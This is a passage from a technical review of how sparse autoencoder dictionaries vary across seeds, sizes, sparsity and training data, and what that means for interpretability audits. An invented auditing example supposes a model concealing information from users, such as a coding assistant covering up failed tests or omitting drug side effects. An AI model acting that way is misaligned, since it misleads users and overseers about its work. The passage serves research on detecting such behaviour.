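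The argument breaks down if different combinations of directions produce the same vector. The spark condition rules this out: no two different combinations of at most k directions may add up to the same vector. Put another way, in any set of 2k directions, none can be a weighted sum of the others. The earlier toy dictionary, with a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) and a₃ = (−0.6, −0.8), meets the condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2. The vector (3, 0.5) equals 3.375 a₁ + 0.625 a₂, but it also equals 2.625 a₁ − 0.625 a₃. (The condition covers negative amounts, which most SAEs don't allow.)

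Song and colleagues adapted the theorem for SAEs. Let d be the number of latents and C(d, k) the number of ways to choose k of them. There is a set of k × C(d, k)² sparse codes, or lists of latent values, with the following property. If two dictionaries A and A′ both satisfy the spark condition and both reproduce the data made from those codes exactly, using at most k latents each time, then

A′ = A P D

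where P only reorders the latents and D only rescales them. Two auditors would then have the same dictionary.

Researchers can check some of these assumptions on a real model. A TopK SAE never has more than k active latents, by construction. Reconstruction error is easy to measure, but it is not close to zero. The GPT-2 dictionaries with 64 active latents fail to reconstruct about 11 percent of the variation in the activations. The spark condition involves too many sets of directions to test directly, so Song and colleagues suggest choosing latent values, decoding them into an activation, and encoding that activation again. If the encoder always returns the original values, the spark condition must hold, because an encoder gives only one output per activation and could not recover two different codes that decode to the same one. The toy encoder fails this test, since it returned 0.8 for two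 latents that should each have been 2.

Nobody can check whether the data contain the required codes, because that depends on the model's true features. The number of examples required is also a problem for large dictionaries. Song and colleagues' simulation, in which TopK SAEs recovered the true directions almost perfectly, used 16 true features with three active at a time, which makes 560 possible sets. The theorem as stated requires 940,800 examples for that case. Hillar and Sommer also prove a smaller bound for random examples, and by that bound the simulation's 50,000 were enough for a unique answer with at least 95 percent probability. With 16,384 latents and 64 active, there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ possible sets, while the GPT-2 dictionaries were trained on a billion tokens. Meeting these bounds is sufficient but not necessary, and real features surely occur in far fewer combinations,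 but the theorem guarantees nothing at that scale.

An SAE can reach a low reconstruction error without finding the right features. Tang and colleagues built a synthetic test with four known directions, and an SAE reached a loss close to zero with directions that matched none of them. Its decoder directions were rotated to compensate for its wrong encoder directions.

### More data helps up to a point

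Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, separate the question of having enough data from the question of whether there is a single answer. They compare an SAE trained on a full sample with one trained on a random fraction of it. The distance between the two dictionaries is

distance(D₁, D₂) = min over P of ‖D₁ − D₂P‖

where P again reorders the latents. They prove that this distance shrinks to zero as the sample grows, for the encoder directions as well as the decoder's, provided that four conditions hold:

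- Both runs minimise the same loss on activations from the same distribution.
- As the sample grows, the loss measured on it approaches the loss on the whole distribution.
- Training gets close to the lowest loss possible on its sample.
- All SAEs with the lowest loss on the whole distribution have the same features, and any SAE with clearly different features has a clearly higher loss.

With enough data, a run that does well on its sample also does well on the whole distribution. By the last condition, its features must then be close to the single best set, so two such runs have features close to each other. This proof applies equally to two seeds and to two sample sizes.

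The last condition assumes most of what we want to know, so the theorem is mainly useful for diagnosing why runs disagree. Two runs that differ only in their seed minimise the same loss, so if they find different features, the cause must be too little data, poor optimisation, or the lack of a single best set of features.

Too little data is part of the reason. Ghosh and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the SAE shared 2.2 percent of its latents with the reference under a strict test of both encoder and decoder. With 50 million, it shared 28.9 percent. Yet the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens scored, on average, within 0.01 of the reference on a 0-to-1 measure of how well the language model predicts text from the reconstructions. Independent runs may overlap less than these figures suggest.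 Ghosh and colleagues publish three example pairs of matched latents for a ReLU SAE, and in two of them the latents have the same position in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same weights.

Training for much longer does not eliminate unstable features. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first but then levelled off at about 8 percent. The remaining instability must come from the optimisation or from the lack of a unique solution.

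### Too many latents, or too few

A dictionary with the wrong number of latents is one reason there may be no single answer. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so Song and colleagues studied this with artificial data. They used two scores, both mean cosine similarities after one-to-one matching. One compares an SAE's directions with the true features, and the other compares two SAEs trained with different seeds.

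With 80 true features and 160 latents, the SAEs scored 0.95 against the truth but only 0.77 against each other. Song and colleagues attribute the gap to ambiguity, in that several latents are good approximations of the same feature and different runs settle on different ones. But part of the gap comes from the scoring, because the comparison with the truth uses only the 80 best-matched latents, while the comparison between runs uses all 160. If half of the latents matched between runs at 0.95, the other half would need to average only 0.59 to produce the overall 0.77.

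With 800 true features and only 80 latents, both scores fell, to 0.75 against the true features and 0.60 between runs. The SAE has to omit or blend most features, and different runs do this differently. Even these scores overstate how much the SAEs recovered. Song and colleagues also ran the same numbers of features and latents with 20-dimensional activations, and the scores were 0.74 and 0.62. By a rough calculation, random directions in 20 dimensions would score about 0.67 against 800 true features, so the SAEs had recovered very little.

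A single dictionary can have too many latents for some concepts and too few for others, because language has a few very common concepts and a long tail of rare ones. To imitate this, Song and colleagues divided the 800 features into ten groups of 80 and made some groups much more common than others. The number of latents a group got was roughly proportional to its frequency raised to the power 1.34, so common groups got more than their share. By that rule, the most common group, with 34 percent of the data, gets about 36 of the dictionary's 80 latents, while the rarest, with 3.4 percent, gets one or two.

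Even 36 latents are too few for 80 features, so no group in that simulation had more latents than features. A larger simulation had 1,000 latents and 50,000 groups of about eight features each. The same rule would give the most common group in that simulation dozens of latents for its eight or so features and leave most groups with none.

This account fits the finding that rare latents match less well across seeds. It also predicts some disagreement about the most common concepts, where latents are plentiful, but the evidence for that is weaker, since the most active latents matched best in the Pythia-160M comparison. At least in that dictionary, a shortage of latents seems to contribute more to disagreement than a surplus does.

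### The same region with different axes

A feature that seems to be missing from a second dictionary may still be there in another form. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features span a region of activation space that recurs across seeds, while the directions chosen within that region vary.

They measured the size of the region by its effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions that a set of directions really uses. It comes from the set's singular values σᵢ, which measure how far the set extends along each of its perpendicular axes:

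effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σ σⱼ

Effective rank measures how many dimensions a set of features uses, and ten axes used equally give an effective rank of 10. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions. In sets of equal size, stable features had an effective rank of about 620 (0.81 times 768), unstable features about 500 (0.65 times), and features that reappeared in at most 1 percent of runs about 450 (0.59 times).

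Unstable features occupy much the same region in every run. The main axes of one dictionary's unstable features describe the unstable features of other dictionaries almost as well as its own. A simple classifier trained to separate unstable directions from the rest in one dictionary works nearly as well on another.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a shared region could produce instability by itself. They made artificial activations with 32 dimensions and 100 true features, placing 80 of the features freely and confining the other 20 to a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds found the 80 free features nearly every time, but features from the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25.

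Any three directions in the plane are linearly dependent, so once two of them can be active together, different combinations can give the same activation. This violates the spark condition, so the uniqueness theorem no longer applies.

However, the simulation result fits this explanation only loosely. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so if a second dictionary had just four latents spread evenly around the plane, every direction in the plane would be close enough to one of them to count as a match. A reappearance probability of 0.25 therefore suggests that many of the learned latents did not lie within the plane, and probably mixed it with other directions. The simulation also differs greatly from GPT-2, where the unstable features occupy some 500 dimensions rather than two. It is not obvious that the spark condition fails in so large a space. Gerasimov and colleagues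 present the shared region as one mechanism and don't claim that it produces every unstable feature.

They also partly recovered the 20 features in the plane. They took examples in which exactly one unstable latent was active, added that latent's direction back to the reconstruction error, and clustered the results. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the SAE's own directions were. This required knowing how many features to look for, so it is not a practical training method. But it shows that ordinary SAE training had not used all the information in the data about the individual features.

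### Concepts that lie on curves

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) argues that many concepts are curved shapes, called manifolds, rather than the single directions assumed so far. In Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week form a loop, and colours form a curved surface arranged by hue and lightness. These shapes affect what the model does. Moving an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" smoothly changed the probabilities of the model's answers.

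An SAE can represent such a shape in two ways. A small, fixed group of latents can be active together and span the space that contains the shape, as two axes do for a circle. Or each latent can cover one patch of the shape, so that different latents fire for different values. Both ways have many equally good solutions, because the axes can rotate and the patches can shift along the curve. Bhalla and colleagues therefore suggest that seeds can produce "different but equally valid decompositions".

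Their own experiments examine how dictionaries represent these shapes, not how seeds differ. They trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and found a messy mixture of the two solutions. Reconstructing a shape well took many more latents than the shape had dimensions. For calendar years, some latents fired on a particular final digit, and so every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

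Simple loops probably explain little of the measured instability. If two sets of four or more patches are each evenly spaced around a circle, every patch in one set has a cosine of at least 0.7 with some patch in the other, however the sets are rotated. Matched latents could still get different labels. For example, one auditor might have a latent for Wednesday and the other a latent for late Wednesday and early Thursday, with a cosine high enough to count as the same feature. Shapes with more dimensions need many more patches before every direction has a close neighbour, so they could also produce unmatched latents.

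### What ideal training would leave

If training always found the lowest possible loss and never ran short of data, only some causes of instability would disappear.

| Cause | Instability after ideal training | What would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Training gets stuck | None, if the best dictionary is unique | Runs with a lower loss agree more |
| Too many latents | Remains, because spare latents have several equally good uses | Agreement rises when the dictionary shrinks |
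| Too few latents | Little, apart from near ties over what to leave out | The second dictionary reconstructs the missing feature's examples badly |
| Shared region | Remains wherever different axes give the same loss | The second dictionary reconstructs those examples well, using different latents |
| Curved concepts | Remains wherever patches can shift without raising the loss | Unmatched latents fire for neighbouring values of one concept |

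An experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues is evidence against the idea that runs differ only because training gets stuck after a bad start. They built a dictionary from features that had reappeared in many runs and trained it briefly. Some of the features then moved to directions that reappeared less often. If bad starting points were the only problem, the dictionary should have kept its original features. Instability also varies with dictionary size, rising with size in some models and layers and falling in others.

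Shared regions and curved concepts are hard to tell apart because a curved shape often lies within a region of few dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues offer a way to distinguish them by which latents fire together. They fit a model that gives each pair of latents a coupling, after accounting for how often each latent fires. Latents that act as axes for the same shape tend to fire together and have positive couplings, while latents that cover separate patches rarely fire together and have negative couplings. In their tests, these couplings grouped latents by concept correctly, but the cosine similarity between directions did not. Matching whole groups across seeds, rather than single latents, would show whether two dictionaries had divided the same shape differently.

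The same kind of test works for a single feature. Paulo and Belrose, for example, found a latent for country names in Supreme Court citations in only one of two dictionaries. One could run the citations through the second dictionary and measure the reconstruction error. A low error would mean that the information is there, spread over other latents, while a high error would mean that the second dictionary lacks the feature.

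A shortage of latents is the most difficult case for an auditor. With ideal training, nearly every run would leave out the same rare features, so two auditors could agree that the model lacks a feature and both be wrong.

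## What changes when the dictionary's size, sparsity or training data changes?

When a dictionary has too few latents for a model's features, training a larger one adds missing features but also changes features the smaller one already had. Sometimes they change so much that latents with the same label in the two dictionaries fire on different texts. The number of active latents and the choice of training text can also alter features. Two competent auditors could easily choose different values for all of these settings, each for good reasons.

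### One latent becomes several

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic compared dictionaries of different sizes and found that one latent in a small dictionary often corresponded to several narrower latents in a larger one, a pattern called feature splitting. For example, one latent in a small dictionary responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) recounts that a larger dictionary had three base64 latents instead: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes plain text.

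The days of the week split in a similar way in GPT-2. In the discussion of *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask describe a dictionary of 768 latents with one latent for weekdays in general. In a dictionary of 49,152 latents, each day had its own latent, and a few other latents covered several days. The direction of the smaller dictionary's weekday latent was close to the average of the single-day directions.

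Sparsity encourages a dictionary to split general latents into more specific ones. If one latent represents punctuation marks and another represents what is specific to commas, every comma needs two active latents. If a single comma latent points along the sum of those two directions, each comma needs only one. The comma latent, the question-mark latent and so on then each include the information about punctuation, and no latent represents punctuation in general.

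Comparing directions can also miss splitting. If a comma latent's direction combines the old punctuation latent's direction with an equally strong, perpendicular comma-specific part, its cosine similarity with the old latent is 0.71. This is just above the usual threshold of 0.7, so the two latents would count as the same feature, although one fires on all punctuation and the other only on commas.

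Splitting is often manageable for an auditor. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) found one latent for tokens starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a lowercase l. An auditor who finds both can use them together.

### A general latent develops gaps

The same paper describes feature absorption, a problem that is harder to notice. The general latent remains and seems to work, but it fails to fire on some cases where a more specific latent fires instead.

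Chanin and colleagues studied first letters because they could check every case. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples of the form "tartan has the first letter: T" and then asked about a new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations and compared it with the closest latent in each of the Gemma Scope dictionaries.

In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines precision, the share of a detector's firings that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases on which it fires.) But it did not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

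Ablation confirmed that this contribution mattered. Removing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for the right letter. When the researchers first removed the S component from the latent's direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

A latent labelled "starts with L" could fail to fire on "lion" for the same reason. Suppose the activation for "lion" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with L" and one for the animal. A dictionary with a latent for each direction reconstructs the activation exactly, with latent values of 1 and 1 and an L1 penalty of 2λ. If the lion latent instead points along the sum of both directions, it can reconstruct the activation alone, with a value of √2. As long as the L latent stays off, the reconstruction is still exact and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. The L latent still fires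 on "lamp" if the dictionary has no lamp latent. Its strongest examples would all be words that start with L, so they would give no reason to doubt the label.

Chanin and colleagues produced this pattern in an SAE with four latents, trained on artificial data with four true features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of both. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this situation. Training a second SAE with a different seed therefore doesn't guard against absorption, because training pushes that SAE towards it too.

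"A is for Absorption" measures absorption in real dictionaries using tokens whose first letter a probe classified correctly but on which all of that letter's main latents were silent. A case counted as absorption if one other latent, with a component along the probe's direction, clearly had the largest effect on the answer. Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The paper describes the measure as an underestimate because it ignores cases in which the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed part.

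Absorption only requires that one feature always implies another, as lying about a test result implies lying. Many concepts in an audit are related this way, so absorption can affect them too, and not just first letters, which are an unusual concept of little interest to auditors.

### New latents and refinements

Bussmann and Leask developed a method called stitching to find out how much of a larger dictionary is missing from a smaller one. They added the latents of a GPT-2 dictionary of size 1,536, one at a time, to the dictionary of size 768. The reconstruction error should fall if the added latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks, and rise if the smaller dictionary already has that information, because the reconstruction then includes it twice.

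They sorted the latents by whether the smaller dictionary had a direction with a cosine above 0.7:

| Latents in the larger dictionary | Total | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| New (no counterpart above 0.7) | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Refinements (counterpart above 0.7) | 879 | 281 | 598 |

By these counts, 43 percent of the larger dictionary was new, though the summary of their post gives about 35 percent. Adding all 657 new latents lowered the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10 percent. The cosine rule identifies new latents well but is less reliable for refinements, almost a third of which also lowered the error.

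One of the new latents fired on the phrase "make sure". The closest direction in the smaller dictionary, for words such as "suggest" and "note", had a cosine similarity of 0.35 with it. Where the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher. The smaller dictionary had therefore lost at least some of this information, rather than just spreading it over other latents.

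Some of these differences could come from the seed and not from the size. Leask and colleagues checked this by comparing GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size, and 94 percent of the latents had a counterpart above 0.7. Between the dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents the figure was 57 percent, so size accounts for most of the gap. (These were ReLU dictionaries, which have been very stable across seeds on GPT-2.)

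Repeating the stitching on two Gemma Scope dictionaries, with about 16,000 and 33,000 latents, gave a threshold of about 0.4 cosine similarity between helpful and redundant latents. An auditor who applied the GPT-2 threshold of 0.7 to Gemma could report that the smaller dictionary lacks features it already covers.

### Latents made of other latents

Leask and colleagues argue that larger dictionaries combine features as well as adding new ones and dividing old ones, so there is no size at which every feature has been divided as far as it can be. For example, if a model represents three colours and three shapes independently, a dictionary of six latents can describe any coloured shape with two active latents. A dictionary of nine can have one latent for each combination, such as "blue square", and needs only one active latent. The sparsity objective therefore favours the larger dictionary,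 although the model has only six features.

To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. It split a latent for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

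Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of a small dictionary trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit their task. They have strong evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, but weaker evidence that large ones contain compounds. The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variation in the directions, and they had to choose its size and sparsity too. GPT-2 may also use "Einstein" as a unit even if the Einstein direction overlaps with those for scientists and Germany. The study covers two models and no very large dictionaries, and it leaves open whether canonical features exist.

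Repeatability isn't a consistent guide to the best dictionary size either. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of features that almost never reappeared under other seeds fell from 21.9 to 8.8 percent at one layer of GPT-2 but rose from 6.2 to 46.8 percent at one layer of Pythia-160M.

### Two auditors look for one concept

Suppose two auditors want to know how often a model conceals something from its user. The numbers in this example are invented. They have the same 1,000 transcripts, of which 200 involve concealment, but they don't know which. Auditor A uses a dictionary of 16,000 latents and auditor B uses one of 131,000. Each finds a latent labelled "concealing information" and counts the transcripts in which it fires.

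| Latents used | True cases found (of 200) | False alarms (of 800) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "concealing information" | 170 | 40 | 85% | 81% |
| B: "concealing information" | 96 | 4 | 48% | 96% |
| B: the same, plus two narrower latents | 174 | 12 | 87% | 94% |

A reports concealment in 210 transcripts and B in 100. B's concealment latent does not activate on most of the transcripts in which a coding assistant covers up failed tests, because a narrower latent has absorbed them. Another narrower latent has absorbed cases in which the model omits a drug's side effects. If B also used these two latents, it would do slightly better than A. But their automatic labels might be "failed software tests" and "drug side effects", which would give B no reason to include them.

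Labelled transcripts would help B find the missing latents. Chanin and colleagues detect splitting by training a classifier on a few latents and checking whether adding one more raises its F1 score by over 0.03, and B could search in the same way. But with labelled transcripts B could also train an ordinary linear probe, and in the first-letter experiments no dictionary did as well as the probes.

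A larger dictionary is sometimes the better choice. If concealment were so rare in the training text that the smaller dictionary had no latent for it, A would find nothing, but B might still have a usable latent.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to get the benefits of both sizes from one dictionary. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains several smaller dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activations without help from the latents outside it. Leaving aside a term that revives dead latents, the loss is

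L(x) = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents only. In their main experiment m took the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

This penalizes absorption. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 and the latent for "short" comes later. If the S latent stays off on "short", the smallest dictionary has to reconstruct that token without the S component, which raises its error. Training therefore pushes the S latent to keep firing on "short".

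Bussmann and colleagues followed one latent through dictionaries of several sizes for a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents, it fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents also had a latent for "Lily", but its general latent for female words still fired on the name.

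On Gemma 2 2B with 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed one latent per letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. However, explained variance fell from 72 to 70 percent, and training took about 50 percent longer.

An auditor in B's position would probably do better with such a dictionary, but two auditors could still disagree. The nested sizes are another hyperparameter and influence which features count as general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features in different training runs or at different sparsity levels.

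### How many latents should be active?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that there is a correct number of active latents per token, and that using a different number changes the features the dictionary learns. Researchers usually treat this number as a trade-off, since fewer latents are easier to read and more latents reconstruct better.

A small invented example shows why. Feature B occurs alone half of the time and together with feature A the other half. Both have strength 1, their directions are perpendicular, and the SAE can use only one latent at a time. A latent that points exactly along B has a squared error of 0 when B is alone and 1 when A is also present, or 0.5 on average. Tilting the latent about 32 degrees towards A lowers the average error to 0.19, so the SAE reconstructs better with a direction that matches neither feature.

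Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect with 50 artificial features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with 11 active latents recovered the true features. With five, every latent was a mixture of features, and with 18, some were mixtures but many were still correct. The SAE with five active latents had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features under the same limit. The mixed dictionary would therefore have ranked above the true one in the usual comparison of reconstruction at a fixed sparsity.

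The mixtures also include negative amounts of features that seldom occur together. In the paper's example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of Harry Potter. Amplifying that latent to see how the model responds would change both features.

Agreement across seeds is not enough to justify a low number of active latents. In the GPT-2 experiments, TopK dictionaries with fewer active latents were more stable across seeds. But when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the true features and allowed slightly too few active latents, 1.8 instead of 2, training moved it away from those features. If training pushes every run to mix the same features, different seeds could produce nearly the same wrong latents. Whether this happened on GPT-2 is unknown, because nobody can check those latents against the model's true features.

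To find a better number of active latents, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute the average absolute cosine between all pairs of directions in a dictionary. Latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions, so this average should be lowest near the correct number, as it was in the artificial data. In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average rose sharply below about 200 active latents. Small sets of latents also predicted known properties of the text best when around 200 latents were active. Many public dictionaries have fewer than 100 active latents.

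The figure of 200 is at most a rough guide. For one layer of Gemma, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range, and the paper recommends the measure more for ruling out bad settings than for choosing an exact one. A setting of 750 active latents appeared too high for some latents and too low for others. In the earlier experiments with the Gemma Scope dictionaries, by contrast, the first-letter latents were cleanest below 200, with about 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. The best setting may well depend on the concept, in which case one dictionary can't be ideal for a whole audit.

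### More data, more agreement, more gaps

Ghosh and colleagues found that more features matched with more data on Gemma 2 2B, and the same happened on other models. As training data increased from 5 million to 50 million tokens, the share of BatchTopK latents that strictly matched the 500-million-token reference rose from 1.1 to 18.2 percent on Qwen3-8B and from 1.7 to 14.9 percent on Pythia-160M. ReLU dictionaries on Gemma started much higher, at 28.4 percent, and reached 47.3 percent.

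Even with only 5 million training tokens, the BatchTopK dictionary on Gemma was still related to the reference. For two thirds of its latents, matching by encoder weights and matching by direction gave the same partner. But matched latents can respond to different things. In one ReLU pair with moderate similarity (between 0.4 and 0.6), the latent from the small run responded to medical topics such as cancer, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

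More data also seems to increase absorption. The table gives the absorption scores that Ghosh and colleagues measured on Qwen3-8B, for dictionaries of about 65,000 latents with roughly 80 active per token:

| SAE type | 5 million tokens | 500 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.026 | 0.120 |
| JumpReLU | 0.010 | 0.167 |
| Matryoshka | 0.018 | 0.026 |

On Gemma 2 2B, ReLU dictionaries trained on the full data scored 0.098 higher than those trained on 5 million tokens. The increase for BatchTopK dictionaries was small and could be due to chance. An auditor who trains for longer may therefore get latents that another auditor is more likely to reproduce but that miss more of the cases their labels suggest. The Matryoshka SAE largely avoided this.

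It is unclear whether data or training time is responsible. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each activation only once. Both can't be true if the batch size was also fixed, because a run on a hundredth of the data would then have a hundredth of the steps.

In the much longer GPT-2 runs by Gerasimov and colleagues, the share of stable features was still rising slowly at 10 billion tokens, although the share of unstable ones had levelled off. Long training evidently helps stabilise features that already reappear in some runs but does little for those that almost never do.

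### Which text the dictionary sees

A dictionary also depends on which activations it is trained on. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples of activations with varied samples from the same corpus, in which each new activation was as far as possible from those already selected. At 5 million tokens on Gemma, activations in the varied sample were 29 percent larger on average than those in the full data. Dictionaries trained on varied samples had better automatic labels in 79 percent of the comparisons, but they preserved the model's predictions less well. The better sample therefore depends on whether an auditor cares more about readable labels or reconstruction.

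*FaithfulSAE* (2025) varies the training text. Its GPT-2 experiments train TopK dictionaries with 12,288 latents on 100 million tokens. The text comes from one of three general collections (the Pile, FineWeb and OpenWebText), from the children's stories of TinyStories, or from GPT-2's own output. The reason for using GPT-2's own output is that outside text may be partly unlike anything the model was trained on. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, the study reports that training on a model's own output improves agreement between seeds.

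That is limited evidence, since it comes from only two seeds per corpus on GPT-2. It also concerns agreement between runs on the same text, so an auditor who trains on web pages could still get a different dictionary from one who trains on the model's output. Self-generated text is also a drawback for a safety audit because a model that conceals things only in unusual circumstances will seldom do so in text it generates freely. The SAE would therefore be trained on few examples of the behaviour the auditor is looking for.

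## Do different dictionaries lead to different conclusions about the model?

Two dictionaries can have many different latents and still support the same conclusions if the latents they don't share have little effect on the model. On ordinary text, the effect of these latents is mostly small. The evidence is less reassuring in experiments on single features and in studies of the scores researchers use to decide which latents and dictionaries to trust.

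### What unstable features contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 by setting either N stable latents or 4N unstable ones to zero, with ten random draws for each N. They then measured how much variance the reduced reconstruction still explained and how well GPT-2 predicted the next token when that reconstruction replaced the layer's activations.

Unstable features fire less often than stable ones, so the experiment masked four times as many of them. Together, the masked unstable features fire about 1.6 times as often as the masked stable ones. Even so, masking the unstable features barely changed explained variance and only modestly worsened prediction, while masking the stable ones worsened both much more. Part of this difference may arise because stable features more often reach high activation values.

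A second experiment supports the same conclusion. The team pooled features from many runs, built new dictionaries of 16,384 latents from the pool, and trained them briefly on about 2 million tokens. A dictionary made of the features most likely to reappear explained almost as much variance as the original. One made of the least likely features did worse than an SAE given the same short training from random weights.

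An auditor who wants to know what a layer mostly represents could therefore use either of two dictionaries and lose little.

### Do matched latents get the same label?

Most different dictionaries do lead to different conclusions about the model. Song and colleagues compared the labels of latents, and the ratings rose steadily with the latents' cosine similarity. The table gives the average rating for 20 sampled pairs in each group, from two TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M.

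| Cosine similarity | Pairs | Label similarity (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.065 to 0.113 | 34 | 1.71 |
| 0.113 to 0.195 | 311 | 2.19 |
| 0.195 to 0.336 | 975 | 3.27 |
| 0.336 to 0.580 | 1,423 | 4.12 |
| 0.580 to 1.000 | 13,640 | 8.28 |

The average rating, weighted by the number of pairs, is about 7.5. Two auditors who read the labels would get a similar impression of about five in six latents. The remaining sixth have an average rating of about 3.6, so their labels would usually describe different things.

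These dictionaries came from the settings that gave the highest consistency, so dictionaries from other settings may do worse. Similar labels show only that two latents activate on similar text. Testing whether the latents do the same thing in the model requires intervening on them.

### Does removing a matched feature have the same effect?

Li tested this in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn an image into a vector for each patch. Li removed one feature's contribution at one layer, let the later layers run, and recorded the change δ in the network's output. Li then did the same with the feature's match from another seed, which gave a change δ′. The output error compares the two changes over a set of images:

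ε = Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²

The error is 0 if the two removals have identical effects and 1 if removing the match does nothing. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means the difference between the two effects is at most half the size of the first effect. A match just passes if its effect points in the same direction but is half as large. If the two effects are equally large, they must point within about 29 degrees of each other to pass.

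In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs, sampled 128 features from each, and matched each feature with a latent in each of the other four SAEs, giving 2,560 pairs per setting. The table also shows how many pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both their directions and their encoder weights.

| Setting | Latents per SAE | Pairs that pass | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Share of those that pass |
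|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 89% |

Chance can't explain these passes. When Li matched features with latents whose directions had stayed random, none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. Shuffling the matches among trained features also produced no passes in 4,608 pairs. A third control used SAEs trained on random numbers with the same covariance as the real activations. One of 2,560 pairs passed in one setting, and none passed in another.

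Li chose the bound of 0.25, but changing it doesn't alter the order of the settings. With a bound of 0.5, 16 percent pass in the first setting and 75 percent in the third.

The strict matching rule is a useful filter, because no pair passed unless both cosines were above 0.7. But at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41 percent of the pairs that met the rule still failed. An auditor who found a close match in a second dictionary would have had only a 59 percent chance that removing it had the same effect as removing the original feature.

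A feature without a close match might still be present in the second dictionary, spread over several latents. Li tried to rebuild such features as weighted sums of all the latents in the second SAE. In each setting, this reproduced the effect for at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 weakly matched pairs. The weights were the same for every image, so a more flexible combination might do better. Still, the result is evidence that most missing features are not easy to rebuild from another dictionary.

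Running the later layers for every removal is slow, so Li also derived a cheaper check from what the two features add at the layer itself:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two latents' directions, ρ is the cosine between their activations across the image tokens, and r is the size of the match's activations relative to the first latent's. If r is 1 and both cosines are 0.9, the error is 2 − 1.62 = 0.38 and the pair fails, so two latents can be very similar on both measures and still not be interchangeable.

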